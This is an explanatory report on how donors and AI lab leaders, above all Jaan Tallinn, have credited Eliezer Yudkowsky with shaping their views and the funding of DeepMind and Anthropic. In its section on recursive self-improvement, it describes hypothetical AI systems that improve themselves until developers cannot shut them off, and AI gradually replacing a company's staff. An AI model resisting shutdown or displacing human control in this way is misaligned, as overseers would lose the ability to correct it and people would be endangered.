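# What donors and AI lab leaders have said about Eliezer Yudkowsky's influence, and what it shows

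## Who is credited, by whom, and for what

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher, born in Chicago in 1979. Since the early 2000s he has argued that a machine more intelligent than people could destroy humanity unless its designers first work out how to give it safe goals. He did not attend high school or college, and he has spent his career working at a small nonprofit and writing on blogs. Yet several people who funded or founded leading AI companies have said publicly that he changed their beliefs or helped bring about those companies.

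Yudkowsky himself wants the companies to stop developing advanced AI. In a 2023 essay for *Time* he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the statements crediting him are right, he helped start the effort to build a technology that he expects to kill everyone. The statements differ in kind as well as in date, so how far they are right depends largely on what each person claimed.

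The organisation around Yudkowsky began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Documents from before the change often call it SIAI. It worked on "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI designed to have a desire not to harm humans. The institute was worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can do. It considered AGI an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

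In those years the institute was known more for an argument than for any technical result. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned one of the institute's supporters, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, by telephone. In the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky said he saw few technical credentials or accomplishments among the institute's people. Tallinn vouched for their intelligence but admitted he knew little of their research output, and he ranked pointing out the problem of friendly AI far above anything else they had done. So people who credit Yudkowsky or his institute are mostly crediting essays, conversations and meetings.

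The essays appeared on two blogs. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers on *Overcoming Bias*, which Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored. In February 2009 Yudkowsky founded *LessWrong*, a community blog about human rationality that became the main online gathering place of what its members call the rationalist community. Much of his writing on both sites was about reasoning in general, and AI was one of several subjects, so a reader who came for the philosophy could become worried about AI.

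The meetings happened mainly at the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference. Tallinn, who spoke there around 2010, told Karnofsky that the Summit was valuable as a place to discuss and spread these ideas. Most researchers then regarded AGI as a fringe subject, so it helped that the Summit, unlike a blog, brought believers and investors together in person. The founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, went there to look for funding.

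### The speakers and their ties to Yudkowsky

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype and sold his shares in 2005. He has more ties to Yudkowsky than anyone else in this report, through both friendship and money. As of April 2026, MIRI credits him on its donor list with more than $1.6 million, including matching funds. He also co-founded two existential-risk organisations, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute.

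Tallinn has also invested in AI companies. He has objected to being described as one of DeepMind's original backers, writing in a comment under the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended with about 1% of the company. In 2021 he led the first funding round, of $124 million, at Anthropic, the AI company that former OpenAI employees set up with safety as its stated focus. He explained in *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, a 2026 episode of the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast *Manifold*, that he turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he saw a conflict of interest with his safety work. They recorded the episode at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that Tallinn supports and whose team also revived *LessWrong*, so he was speaking from well inside the community that Yudkowsky started.

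Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, reportedly funded both DeepMind and the Singularity Institute. Two discussions of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of DeepMind's co-founder and chief, Demis Hassabis, mention the DeepMind investment. Digitopoly's *Book Review* (2026) says that Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, backed the company, and *Book review*, on *LessWrong*, dates his investment to 2010. Thiel also gave the Singularity Institute early financial support, according to StationLM's *The Last Invention*, but this is an automated summary of a podcast, which is weak evidence for a payment, and it doesn't explain why he gave.

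Shane Legg, a New Zealander, founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010 and is now its Chief AGI Scientist. In the early 2000s he and the researcher Ben Goertzel brought the term "artificial general intelligence" into wider use. Before founding DeepMind, Legg wrote his 2008 doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, the Singularity Institute's central subject, and he won a $10,000 prize for it. Biographical accounts usually say the Singularity Institute awarded the prize, but TEDAI's *Shane Legg*, a conference biography, calls it the Canadian Singularity Institute research prize, so the money may have come from a Canadian affiliate.

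Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is the kind of company Yudkowsky wants governments to halt. His visible connection to Yudkowsky is public argument on Twitter, with no gift or investment like those that connect Tallinn to MIRI.

### The main statements

Tallinn has credited Yudkowsky or the institute at least three times over fifteen years, in the call with Karnofsky, in a 2018 interview, and on the podcast with Hsu. The interview took place at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (Labenz and Tallinn, 2018) gives the transcript.

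Altman credited Yudkowsky in a single short Twitter post, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced the same month. The story connecting Yudkowsky with Thiel and Legg is second-hand. The reviewer millicosm retells it in *Book Review* from Mallaby's biography. The list also includes, for contrast, a remark that Tallinn quoted to Karnofsky from Moshe Looks, whom Tallinn described as the lead AGI developer at Google.

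| Date | Speaker | Venue | What the speaker credits or praises | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By May 2011 | Moshe Looks, as Tallinn quotes him | Winter Intelligence Conference, Oxford | Yudkowsky is right, and AI developers should listen to him | Karnofsky and Tallinn |
| 10 May 2011 | Jaan Tallinn | Telephone interview with Holden Karnofsky | The Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem of friendly AI to his attention | Karnofsky and Tallinn |
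| 2018 | Jaan Tallinn | Effective Altruism Global, San Francisco | Yudkowsky's posts on *Overcoming Bias* convinced him that self-improving AI could go badly wrong | Labenz and Tallinn |
| 3 February 2023 | Sam Altman | Twitter | Yudkowsky sped up AGI, helped DeepMind to get funding and mattered to the decision to start OpenAI | Smoking Robot |
| March 2026 | Sebastian Mallaby, as millicosm retells him | Biography of Demis Hassabis | Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel | millicosm |
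| Late April 2026 | Jaan Tallinn | *Manifold* podcast | Yudkowsky brought him into the subject of AI risk | Hsu |

Half the entries in the table come from Tallinn, so a count of statements overstates the number of independent witnesses. The entries about Thiel and Legg come from a biographer and his reviewer, about sixteen years after the event, rather than from the two men themselves. Tallinn's earliest statement, from 2011, names the institute, while his later two name Yudkowsky. The difference may have mattered little in 2011, since the institute had grown up around Yudkowsky, but Karnofsky had also asked Tallinn about the institute, and Tallinn answered that question.

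### Persuasion, introduction and cause

The word "influence" covers several things that these speakers might mean, and it helps to pull them apart before testing any of them.

A persuasion claim is a statement that someone's arguments changed the speaker's beliefs. Tallinn made one in 2018, when he traced his concern to Yudkowsky's case about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement makes the next easier. His 2011 remark is a little weaker if taken literally, because a group can bring a problem to someone's attention without convincing him that it is serious. But Tallinn was convinced by then, since in the same call he put the probability of death from an AGI disaster in double digits.

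An introduction claim is a statement that someone brought together people who then made a deal or founded something. Mallaby's story about Thiel is an example. For it to be true, Yudkowsky must have introduced Thiel to the two founders, and the investment must have followed. It doesn't depend on what any of them believed about superintelligence, since Thiel could have disbelieved every essay Yudkowsky wrote and still have liked the founders.

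A causal claim is a statement that someone's actions helped bring about an outcome, such as the founding of a company. It is the broadest of the three kinds of claim, because someone can help cause a company to exist by persuading its founder, introducing him to an investor, or provoking a rival. Altman's post combines several claims. He says that Yudkowsky got many people, including Altman, interested in AGI, which is close to a persuasion claim, although interest is less than agreement. He also makes causal claims about DeepMind and OpenAI without explaining how Yudkowsky influenced either. The DeepMind claim may refer to the introduction that Mallaby describes, but Altman does not say.

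Endorsement differs from all of these because someone who endorses a view praises it without saying that it changed anyone. Looks told an audience of AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky, which is strong praise from a person in his position, but he could have held the same opinions before reading any of Yudkowsky's work. Donations are limited as evidence of influence for the same reason. Thiel's early support for the institute, if StationLM is right about it, suggests that he thought the work worth funding, but he may already have thought so when he first heard of it.

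People can also credit Yudkowsky with influence without endorsing his views. Altman credited him with hastening what Yudkowsky warns against, so Altman's post can hardly count as agreement with the warning. Tallinn offered both credit and endorsement in 2026. He told Hsu's audience that Yudkowsky had brought him into the subject, which is a claim about influence, and added as an endorsement that he had not seen Yudkowsky go completely off base since.

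None of this yet shows whether a person was needed. Suppose a retired shipowner is deciding whether to pay for a flood wall in his town. Anna, a hydrologist, convinces him on Monday with her figures. Two of her colleagues were due to show him the same figures later that week, so he would have decided to pay by Friday without her. The wall must also cross a strip of riverbank whose owner has moved abroad. Ben, a neighbour with no opinion about floods, is the only person in town who has her address, and the wall can be built only because he passes it on.

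Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a person. Anna was persuasive, but her counterfactual influence on the wall is close to zero, because without her it would have been delayed by a few days at most. Ben persuaded nobody, but the wall would not exist without him. If a reporter asks the shipowner years later who was responsible, he will probably name Anna, honestly describing how he came to believe in the wall. He cannot easily tell whom he would have met if she had not come first.

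Yudkowsky's role is like Anna's in Tallinn's statements and closer to Ben's in Mallaby's story. Tallinn's statements don't show whether another writer was about to make the same argument, and Mallaby's story doesn't show whether another guest at the Summit could have introduced the founders to Thiel.

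## How Jaan Tallinn says he was persuaded

Tallinn has told the story of his persuasion at least five times since 2011. His latest account, from a 2026 conversation with Hsu, is the most detailed. He said he came across Yudkowsky's writing in 2007 or 2008, when he was still at Skype and had started looking for something else to do. He estimated that there were about a thousand essays. On *Overcoming Bias* they were mixed in with Robin Hanson's posts, in what seemed to him a random order, and many had long comment threads.

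Tallinn wrote software to make Yudkowsky's posts easier to read. It copied them from the site, put them in chronological order, and added a note to each link so that he knew whether to click on it. It also cut off each comment thread after Yudkowsky's last reply. Tallinn kept reading until he concluded that "this man can write faster than I can read", then emailed Yudkowsky, whom he didn't know. They met in 2009. Tallinn told Hsu that he was "sold" after the meeting. He thought this would be the most important topic in the world and that he had to do something about it.

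The meeting took place in March 2009 at a restaurant in San Francisco's airport and lasted four hours, according to a 2023 Semafor profile, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*.

### Was it the essays or the meeting?

Nearly every version centres on Yudkowsky or his institute, but the versions differ on what persuaded Tallinn. At Effective Altruism Global in 2018, Tallinn credited the posts, saying that Yudkowsky had made the case for recursive self-improvement so clearly that he "bought into" it. He did not mention a meeting. According to Semafor, Tallinn was a sceptic until he met with Yudkowsky. In 2026 Tallinn said that the posts led to the email and that the meeting convinced him.

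These accounts can all be true. Tallinn may have found the essays good enough to justify an email and still had doubts that only a conversation could remove. "Sceptic" is also Semafor's paraphrase, and Tallinn may have used a milder word. Whether the essays alone persuaded him still affects how much credit Yudkowsky personally deserves. Another clear writer with the same argument might have persuaded Tallinn too if the essays were enough. But if he needed four hours of answers to his own objections, he needed someone who knew the subject well enough to give them, and few people did in 2009.

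The idea he remembers best also varies. In 2018 it was recursive self-improvement. In a 2019 interview with Vox, he recalled being struck that the human brain would soon stop being the main thing shaping the future. This idea is broader than recursive self-improvement, because machines could take over that role slowly, through ordinary engineering, without redesigning themselves. A person could easily hold both ideas after reading a thousand essays, and which one he mentions may depend on the interviewer's question.

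There is less evidence from the years closest to the events. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Tallinn in 2018, remembered hearing him speak at a Singularity Summit eight years earlier. Tallinn had said that he had probably just finished the most successful project of his life and was trying to work out what to do next. This fits the account of him looking for a new subject, but the remark doesn't mention Yudkowsky. Labenz also recalled that Tallinn had worried from the beginning about a "Yudkowsky-style" scenario in which AI gets out of control quickly. This is useful because it comes from someone other than Tallinn, although Labenz was also recalling events from eight years earlier. The earliest dated record is still Tallinn's 2011 call with Holden Karnofsky, two years after the airport meeting. On that call, Tallinn credited the institute.

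Later press reports add little. A November 2026 article on the Czech news site CzechCrunch, *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, dates Tallinn's conviction to around 2008, which would put it before the meeting. An article from the same month in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic*, cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter who said that Yudkowsky had influenced Tallinn's views on AI. This person may have known it first-hand or heard it from Tallinn, who had been saying so in public for years.

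### The argument for recursive self-improvement

Tallinn attributes the idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965, more than forty years before Tallinn came across it on a blog. The following version of the argument combines Tallinn's explanations from 2018 and 2026.

1. Designing an AI is itself intellectual work, so a capable enough AI can do part of it. Coding agents already write some of the software that companies need to train the next generation of models, and chip designers use AI to design the chips that will run it.
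2. A better AI does this work better, so the next improvement comes sooner. Tallinn compares this to an epidemic, in which more viruses cause more infections and the infections produce more viruses.
3. Some of these improvements need nothing from the outside world. Better chips have to go through a factory, but a program that improves its own software could go through many rounds of improvement inside one data centre.
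4. People might then lose the ability to stop it. In 2018 Tallinn imagined an accident in a laboratory working on meta-learning, which means getting a system to learn how to learn. The system starts to improve its own learning, and soon its developers can no longer turn it off.
5. Such a system would have no built-in reason to keep the world fit for people. Tallinn's example was temperature. A change of a hundred degrees is tiny on an astronomical scale, but it would kill everyone within minutes, and a machine might not care.

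The second step gives exponential growth, but that alone isn't enough for a sudden loss of control. Ten doublings make something about a thousand times larger. Governments would have a decade to notice and respond if each doubling took a year, but less than two weeks if each took a day. So the fast version of the scenario, which people in the field call "fast takeoff", depends heavily on the third step, because factories and power stations would slow down any loop that has to wait for them.

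The loop could also stop, because the easy improvements tend to come first. If an AI becomes twice as good at research but the remaining problems are three times as hard, each improvement takes longer than the last and progress stalls. The argument holds only if ability grows faster than difficulty. Nobody in 2009 had an AI that could do useful AI research, so Tallinn had to judge this by reasoning, without measurements.

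The objection he hears most often, which concerns the fourth step, is that people could simply pull the plug. He told Hsu that this works only while an AI needs people to maintain its infrastructure. He compared the problem to COVID, which is still going despite governments' attempts to stop it. This is a good reply to the idea that an off switch is always enough, but it depends on the AI already being able to look after itself, so it gives people who doubt that AI will get that far no reason to change their minds.

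### Looking for a bug

In 2018, Tallinn explained how he judges arguments like this. He said that programming full-time gives people a feel for fully specified thought, because a computer won't fill in what the programmer leaves vague. When he hears an argument, he asks whether the speaker is using metaphors to conflate different things or describing something a machine could, in principle, follow. Then he looks for a bug, meaning a step that doesn't work. If he can't find one, he gives the conclusion some probability.

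This is how he assessed what he called "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute". The method helps an outsider because he can apply it without asking whether the speaker has a degree, and Yudkowsky had none. Labenz said that Tallinn had not seemed to care about credentials when they first met, and that he would spend time with anyone who had an interesting idea about AI.

But the comparison with programming also shows a weakness in the method. Tallinn said programming had taught him humility because he would be confident that a program would work, run it, and find that it didn't. He would fix the mistake, run it again, and find another. So a programmer can read his own code carefully and still miss bugs that he finds only by running it. Nobody could test the argument about superintelligence this way in 2009, so a reader who found no flaw in it was relying on the kind of check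 that, in Tallinn's own experience, often gave the wrong answer.

Tallinn's reading software may also have made bugs in the argument harder to find. It dropped everything after Yudkowsky's last reply in a thread, so Tallinn would have seen the objections Yudkowsky answered and missed some that he left unanswered. This gave Yudkowsky some control over which criticisms Tallinn saw, though the software was a sensible way to save time and many of the missing comments were probably not worth reading.

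When Tallinn finds no bug in an argument, he gives it "some probability mass" but does not treat it as proven. That leaves room for other arguments and helps to explain why his views changed as more people entered the field.

### From one scenario to several

By 2018 Tallinn had become less certain about how AI would go wrong. More researchers had joined the field with more hypotheses, and he could not find flaws in all of them. He told Labenz that he missed the days when there was "just one fairly crisp idea" of the danger. He had recently funded a project in Berkeley to reconcile the competing ideas, hoping to get a compact picture again.

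The alternative Tallinn described in most detail involved deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, in which a system learns from large amounts of data. Deep learning might produce machines at least as capable as people that could not understand their own workings. They would then be unable to redesign themselves, so there would be no immediate danger of a fast takeoff in a laboratory. But people would no longer be the smartest planners on the planet, and he thought this could make the whole world unstable. He called the scenario messier and less clearly defined than the original, but plausible.

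This removes the part of the argument that Tallinn had credited to Yudkowsky's posts but keeps the worry. He still thought the original scenario was one way that things could go massively wrong. He also ranked engineered biology close to AI as a danger because it is cheaper to misuse. But he noted that people can use intelligence to control biology and may not be able to do the same with AI.

By 2026 he was explaining self-improvement differently. He asked Hsu's listeners to imagine an AI company that gradually replaces its staff with AI, finally replaces its chief executive, and carries on developing AI with no people left. The AI in this story needs no sudden insight into its own design, because competition rewards companies that remove slow and expensive humans. Eventually, he suggested, data centres might outbid farms for land. He still considered the laboratory accident a possible shortcut,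 and warned that every detail added to a scenario makes it less likely.

Tallinn's views have broadened, and he now draws on more sources. When an interviewer on the same recording asked whom he listens to, he first named the *AI 2027* team, whose detailed forecast of AI development he had supported, and then Yudkowsky. He mostly defers to that team and to others in the community on how soon advanced AI will arrive. So Yudkowsky influenced him mainly by getting him started.

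### What he did with his money

Tallinn's giving is a better guide to his beliefs than his statements are. After 2009 he set out to support the few small groups that existed and to make the subject respectable, especially in universities. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and two years later he co-founded the Future of Life Institute. He also put his reputation as a practical engineer behind the arguments.

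At first he gave seed money to capable people who wanted to work on existential risk, and he gave more to those who stayed and became productive. He said in 2018 that he had supported between ten and twenty organisations and projects in this way over about a decade. In 2017 he decided to give much more, because he thought it quite likely that the human economy would not survive the arrival of human-level AI, which would make any money he had saved worthless. This suggests that his beliefs about AI motivated his giving, and not only a liking for the company of clever people.

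Tallinn needed help to give on this scale. He worked first with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports researchers in the field, and with Andrew Critch, who played a key role in making the grants. BERI later announced that it would hand this grant-making over to other teams and that Critch would oversee the change.

Tallinn (2020) set out his policies in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge* and publicly committed to giving at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, each year from 2020 to 2024. The figures he has published for two of those years are well above the minimum.

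| Year | Minimum under the pledge | Grants he reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2024 | $42 million | $51 million |

These are "endpoint grants", which go to organisations that do the work themselves. The first total is slightly too high, because it includes some grants of another kind. Tallinn (2022) wrote in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* that $1.9 million of it went to groups that make grants of their own. Without that sum, he would still be well over his commitment. The 2024 figure leaves out another $2 million for administration and software. Tallinn (2025) added in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he had granted more than $4 million in the first three months of 2025 and had pledged at least $10 million to that year's round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

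The Survival and Flourishing Fund is now a main channel for Tallinn's giving. A group of recommenders estimate how much good each applicant would do with an extra dollar, Tallinn adds his own estimates, and the fund calculates its recommendations from these numbers. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names him as the funder and includes the Agent Foundations Field Network on its list of groups. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals, and Yudkowsky's institute did much to establish it.

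MIRI has received only a small part of Tallinn's money. It credits him with about $1.6 million, roughly 3% of what he gave in 2024 alone. The real share may be higher if MIRI's list leaves out money that came through funds he finances. Even so, Tallinn seems to be motivated more by the problem Yudkowsky persuaded him of than by loyalty to Yudkowsky, which would probably have led him to give MIRI more.

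He has also paid for work that has little to do with Yudkowsky's worries. Fortune (2020) reported that he gave cryptocurrency to Faculty AI, a London company he had previously invested in, for a programme on present-day problems such as biased algorithms and data privacy. The two gifts, made in January 2018 and March 2020, were worth about $750,000 in total at the time, nearly half of what MIRI credits him with giving it overall.

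Tallinn's donations are good evidence that he believes in the danger, but much weaker evidence about who convinced him. In a reply under his 2024 overview, he explained that when he became interested in AI safety, nearly everyone who knew about it was in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so he found his collaborators in those places. The institute, which sponsored *Overcoming Bias*, might eventually have reached him if Yudkowsky had not, though perhaps not as early as 2009.

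### Why he invested in AI companies

Tallinn invested in two of the most important companies building advanced AI, which doesn't fit a simple story of conversion. He has known Demis Hassabis since about 2011, and he invested in DeepMind and sat on its board, according to Semafor.

He told Semafor that he made these investments to "displace money that doesn't care", so that at least some of a company's owners would worry about safety. He told the Estonian business daily Äripäev, as CzechCrunch quotes him, that he invests in AI companies so that he can be there and talk to people. Both reasons depend on the companies going ahead without his money. If his money lets a company start or grow faster, he is adding to the danger he wants to reduce.

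Tallinn told Semafor that he had been of two minds about Anthropic, because a company focused on safety was good but one more company was also "proliferation". He had also told Labenz in 2018, three years before he led Anthropic's first funding round, that an organisation that tries both to do good and to make a profit has to trade one against the other, so he supported almost entirely nonprofits. He was equally doubtful about companies that promised to do fundamental AI research and turn it into a commercial advantage, which he said almost never works.

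That last remark makes it hard to believe that he invested in Anthropic mainly to get rich. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* cites a CNBC report in which people familiar with the deal said he did not expect it to be profitable. Friendly insiders might say this about any investor, but it agrees with what Tallinn had said publicly before Anthropic existed.

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, may also have played a part in the Anthropic investment. Semafor reports that Tallinn met Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, through MIRI. NDTV Profit and Rzeczpospolita, both drawing on CNBC, say the two men connected through effective altruism. The same people often belonged to both circles, so these may be two descriptions of the same connection. Tallinn later offered to fund safety research at OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, and met him regularly, but in the end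 put no money into OpenAI. Semafor reports that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard Amodei was leaving to start a company, while CzechCrunch says the founders approached Tallinn.

Tallinn's choice for the board also shows whom he trusted to help oversee a company building the technology that Yudkowsky feared. Twelve years after the airport meeting, having turned down a seat himself, he argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, who had moved to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Tallinn said he was looking for someone who would represent his concerns.

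Tallinn invested in Anthropic again in 2022. CzechCrunch reports Forbes's estimate that he put in about $60 million altogether through his investment company, Metaplanet. In 2025 he told the Estonian site foundME, whose interview appears in Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), that several funding rounds had diluted his share considerably. Forbes put it at 1.15% when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. At the offer price, that was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he had paid, although a temporary ban on sales by earlier shareholders kept him from selling immediately.

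By his own account, Tallinn's investments have done less well at making AI safer. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded did not sign. "Plan A failed", he told Semafor. He still thought Anthropic was more careful than its rivals, but he was not sure anyone should be doing what it did. Three years later, he told another interviewer on Hsu's podcast that Hassabis had once hoped to build a comfortable lead at DeepMind, then stop and use it to work on safety. Tallinn said that plan stopped working when OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic, whose first funding round he had led, and xAI.

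When Hsu asked whether Tallinn had helped persuade Anthropic to delay releasing its Mythos model, he said he had not done so directly, because each shareholder has less influence as the company grows. After years of talking to legislators, with little success under the current American administration, he is now trying to build public demand for rules that would bind all the AI companies at once.

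## Peter Thiel, Shane Legg and the funding of DeepMind

Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, was already a large investor in DeepMind when Tallinn's fund joined. It had backed the company after DeepMind's founders met Thiel in California in August 2010. Altman probably had this deal in mind in his 2023 post. The deal depended on several people, and Yudkowsky contributed to it, but probably only a little.

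The founders badly needed an investor. "Finding initial funding for this was very hard," Hassabis recalled, as quoted in Tremendous' *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind* (2026). The post, by an angel investor, argues that the refusals were reasonable because DeepMind had no product and no revenue. Mallaby gave the podcaster Tim Ferriss another reason in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*. He said that in 2010 AI could not even recognise a photo of a cat, and Hassabis was asking people to pay for a machine that could do almost anything.

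### The meeting in August 2010

Hassabis gave a talk at the Singularity Summit in 2010 on how neuroscience could help to build AGI, according to the page for DeepMind's podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*. According to millicosm's retelling of Mallaby's biography, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel.

Hassabis's own account of meeting Thiel centers on chess. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), relaying a *New York Times* report, describes him arriving at a party at Thiel's home with a plan. He knew that Thiel loved chess and said he had been preparing for the meeting for a year. An unofficial online chapter-by-chapter summary of Mallaby's book adds that he had "literally one minute" with Thiel in a room full of people with ideas to pitch.

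Hassabis used his minute with Thiel to ask why chess was such a remarkable game, and answered that it was the tension between the bishop and the knight. Players value the two pieces about equally, but the bishop controls long diagonals and the knight can reach squares that the bishop never can. Thiel had not thought of the game that way. He agreed to see Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman the next day, and Hassabis later said that Thiel decided during that first meeting to invest.

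When he talked to Ferriss, Mallaby instead emphasised Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund who had worked with Thiel at PayPal. Nosek had persuaded the firm to back Elon Musk's rocket company heavily and was looking for another founder like Musk. According to Mallaby, Nosek "got Founders Fund across the line". LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, has a shorter version in which Hassabis meets Thiel at Yudkowsky's annual conference, which Thiel funded.

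| Account | Setting | What won Thiel or his firm over | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| millicosm, retelling Mallaby | Singularity Summit | Not given, but Yudkowsky made the introduction | Not given |
| Chapter summary of Mallaby | Summit, at Thiel's house | Hassabis's question about chess | £1.4 million |
| Business Insider | Party at Thiel's house | Hassabis's remarks about chess | About $2.25 million |
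| Mallaby, speaking to Ferriss | US West Coast | Hassabis himself, and Nosek's enthusiasm for him | $2 million |
| LittleSis | Yudkowsky's conference | Not given | Not given |

The reported sums differ less than they seem to. A pound bought about $1.60 in late 2010, so £1.4 million was roughly $2.24 million, almost exactly the figure in Business Insider. The chapter summary converts it to $1.85 million, which implies a much weaker pound than when Thiel's firm would have invested. Mallaby's $2 million may be a round number. He told Ferriss that it bought half the company.

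The different settings can probably be reconciled too. A conference with a programme of talks is unlikely to have taken place in Thiel's living room, so the chapter summary may have confused the Summit with a party Thiel gave around the same time.

It is harder to say who brought Hassabis and Thiel together. Both accounts could be true, since Yudkowsky could have made the introduction and Hassabis could then have used his minute to talk about chess. But the chess story is better supported. Hassabis has told it himself, and DeepMind promoted its podcast episode by mentioning that chess had helped him get funding. The claim that Yudkowsky introduced them comes from a reviewer who condensed a 480-page book into a few pages, and the chapter summary of the same book describes the meeting with Thiel without mentioning Yudkowsky.

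The introduction may still have happened. The chess story comes mainly from Hassabis, and in it he wins the money through his own preparation. People who tell such stories often leave out whoever introduced them. Hassabis also had less reason than Legg to think of Yudkowsky as important, because he "was never part of the Singularity crowd", in Mallaby's words, quoted in the *LessWrong* review of Mallaby's book.

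### How much of this depended on Yudkowsky?

Yudkowsky's best claim to credit is the Summit itself, because without him there would probably have been no institute, and so no Summit of this kind. But Thiel helped pay for the event, and the institute's staff worked on it. Michael Vassar of the institute, for instance, moderated a panel at the 2009 Summit that included Yudkowsky and Thiel, according to a report at the time in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society.

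Legg, unlike Hassabis, knew the people around the institute, and he seems to have got Hassabis to the Summit. It isn't clear who connected with the Summit gave Hassabis a place on the programme, but Yudkowsky, Vassar or another member of staff may have had a say. The speaking slot probably helped, since it showed Thiel that the organisers took Hassabis seriously.

Yudkowsky's personal introduction probably mattered less, because Hassabis had other ways to reach Thiel. He was already speaking at a conference that Thiel helped to fund, and he went to a party at Thiel's house. Without Yudkowsky, Legg or Vassar could have introduced them, or Hassabis could have approached Thiel himself and asked about chess. Hassabis had also picked Thiel out well in advance. If he really prepared for a year, he was planning his approach by the summer of 2009, around the time he met Legg at University College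 London.

As far as these accounts show, Yudkowsky had little to do with the decision to invest. Thiel explained the decision to Mallaby by describing the kind of founder he looks for. He thought that people like Hassabis have one company in them, and that Hassabis would have built AGI at a university if a university had let him. A founder with a mission like this is unlikely to give up when the work gets hard. Nosek was even keener, and when the other partners balked at investing in a London company, he offered to fly there for board meetings.

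Yudkowsky may also have made AGI seem plausible to Thiel, and if he did, that helped DeepMind more than the introduction did. Thiel was willing to listen to a pitch about AGI in 2010, when almost nobody else was. By then he had been around the institute and its ideas for some time, and a donor who hears the same argument every year may come to find it normal.

Nobody has shown that Yudkowsky's influence led Thiel to back DeepMind. Thiel likes bets that other investors reject, and the *LessWrong* review gives this as part of his reason for backing the company. He might have supported both Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind because he already liked unusual ideas about the future.

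### Other ways to get the money

According to Mallaby's book, the closest Hassabis had come to landing a real investor before Thiel was David Gammon, an eccentric British financier. Gammon saw building AGI as a religious project and told Mallaby that it was about finding "God's algorithm". He did not need Yudkowsky's essays to take the idea seriously. Still, the founders went to California to look for funding after talking to him, which suggests that they could not count on his money.

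Elon Musk and Tallinn invested later. DeepMind planned to raise $65 million in its third round, with Founders Fund in the lead. But Founders Fund got nervous, and according to the chapter summary of Mallaby's book, its partners pulled out of leading the round and the plan failed. Solina Chau, who ran the Hong Kong firm Horizons Ventures and had met Hassabis in 2012, then invested $13.6 million. Founders Fund put in $9.2 million, and the round closed at just over $25 million.

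By the time Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the company had raised more than $50 million, so Thiel's first cheque was less than 5% of the total. It mattered out of proportion to its size, because Chau, Musk and Tallinn invested in a company that already had researchers, an office and a well-known backer. DeepMind would have had none of these in 2010 without someone willing to invest first.

Without the Summit, DeepMind might still have found funding, but later or in smaller amounts. A delay could have mattered a great deal, because the company hired its researchers before the big technology firms were competing hard for them. If it had started in 2013, it would have had to bid against Google for the same people. But Hassabis might also have reached Thiel some other way within months, since he was persuasive and had already decided to approach him.

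### What Shane Legg says about himself

Legg was also the co-founder most worried about superintelligence, and Mallaby told Ferriss that a talk Legg gave in 2009 led to the founding of the company. In the talk, Legg argued that superintelligence would arrive around 2030, because algorithms, data and computers were all improving, and then said that it might be threatening and hard to control. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, he turned the question back on them, half laughing. If Yudkowsky had given Legg these ideas, he could claim some credit for DeepMind even without having introduced anyone to Thiel.

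Legg himself names a different influence, the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He told TIME that he first predicted a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 while working as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. That was more than two decades before the interview, so Legg was thinking about AGI around the time Yudkowsky's institute began, or soon after. Reading Kurzweil explains why Legg expected human-level AI, but it doesn't explain as well why he thought it would be dangerous, because Kurzweil is known mainly as an optimist about it.

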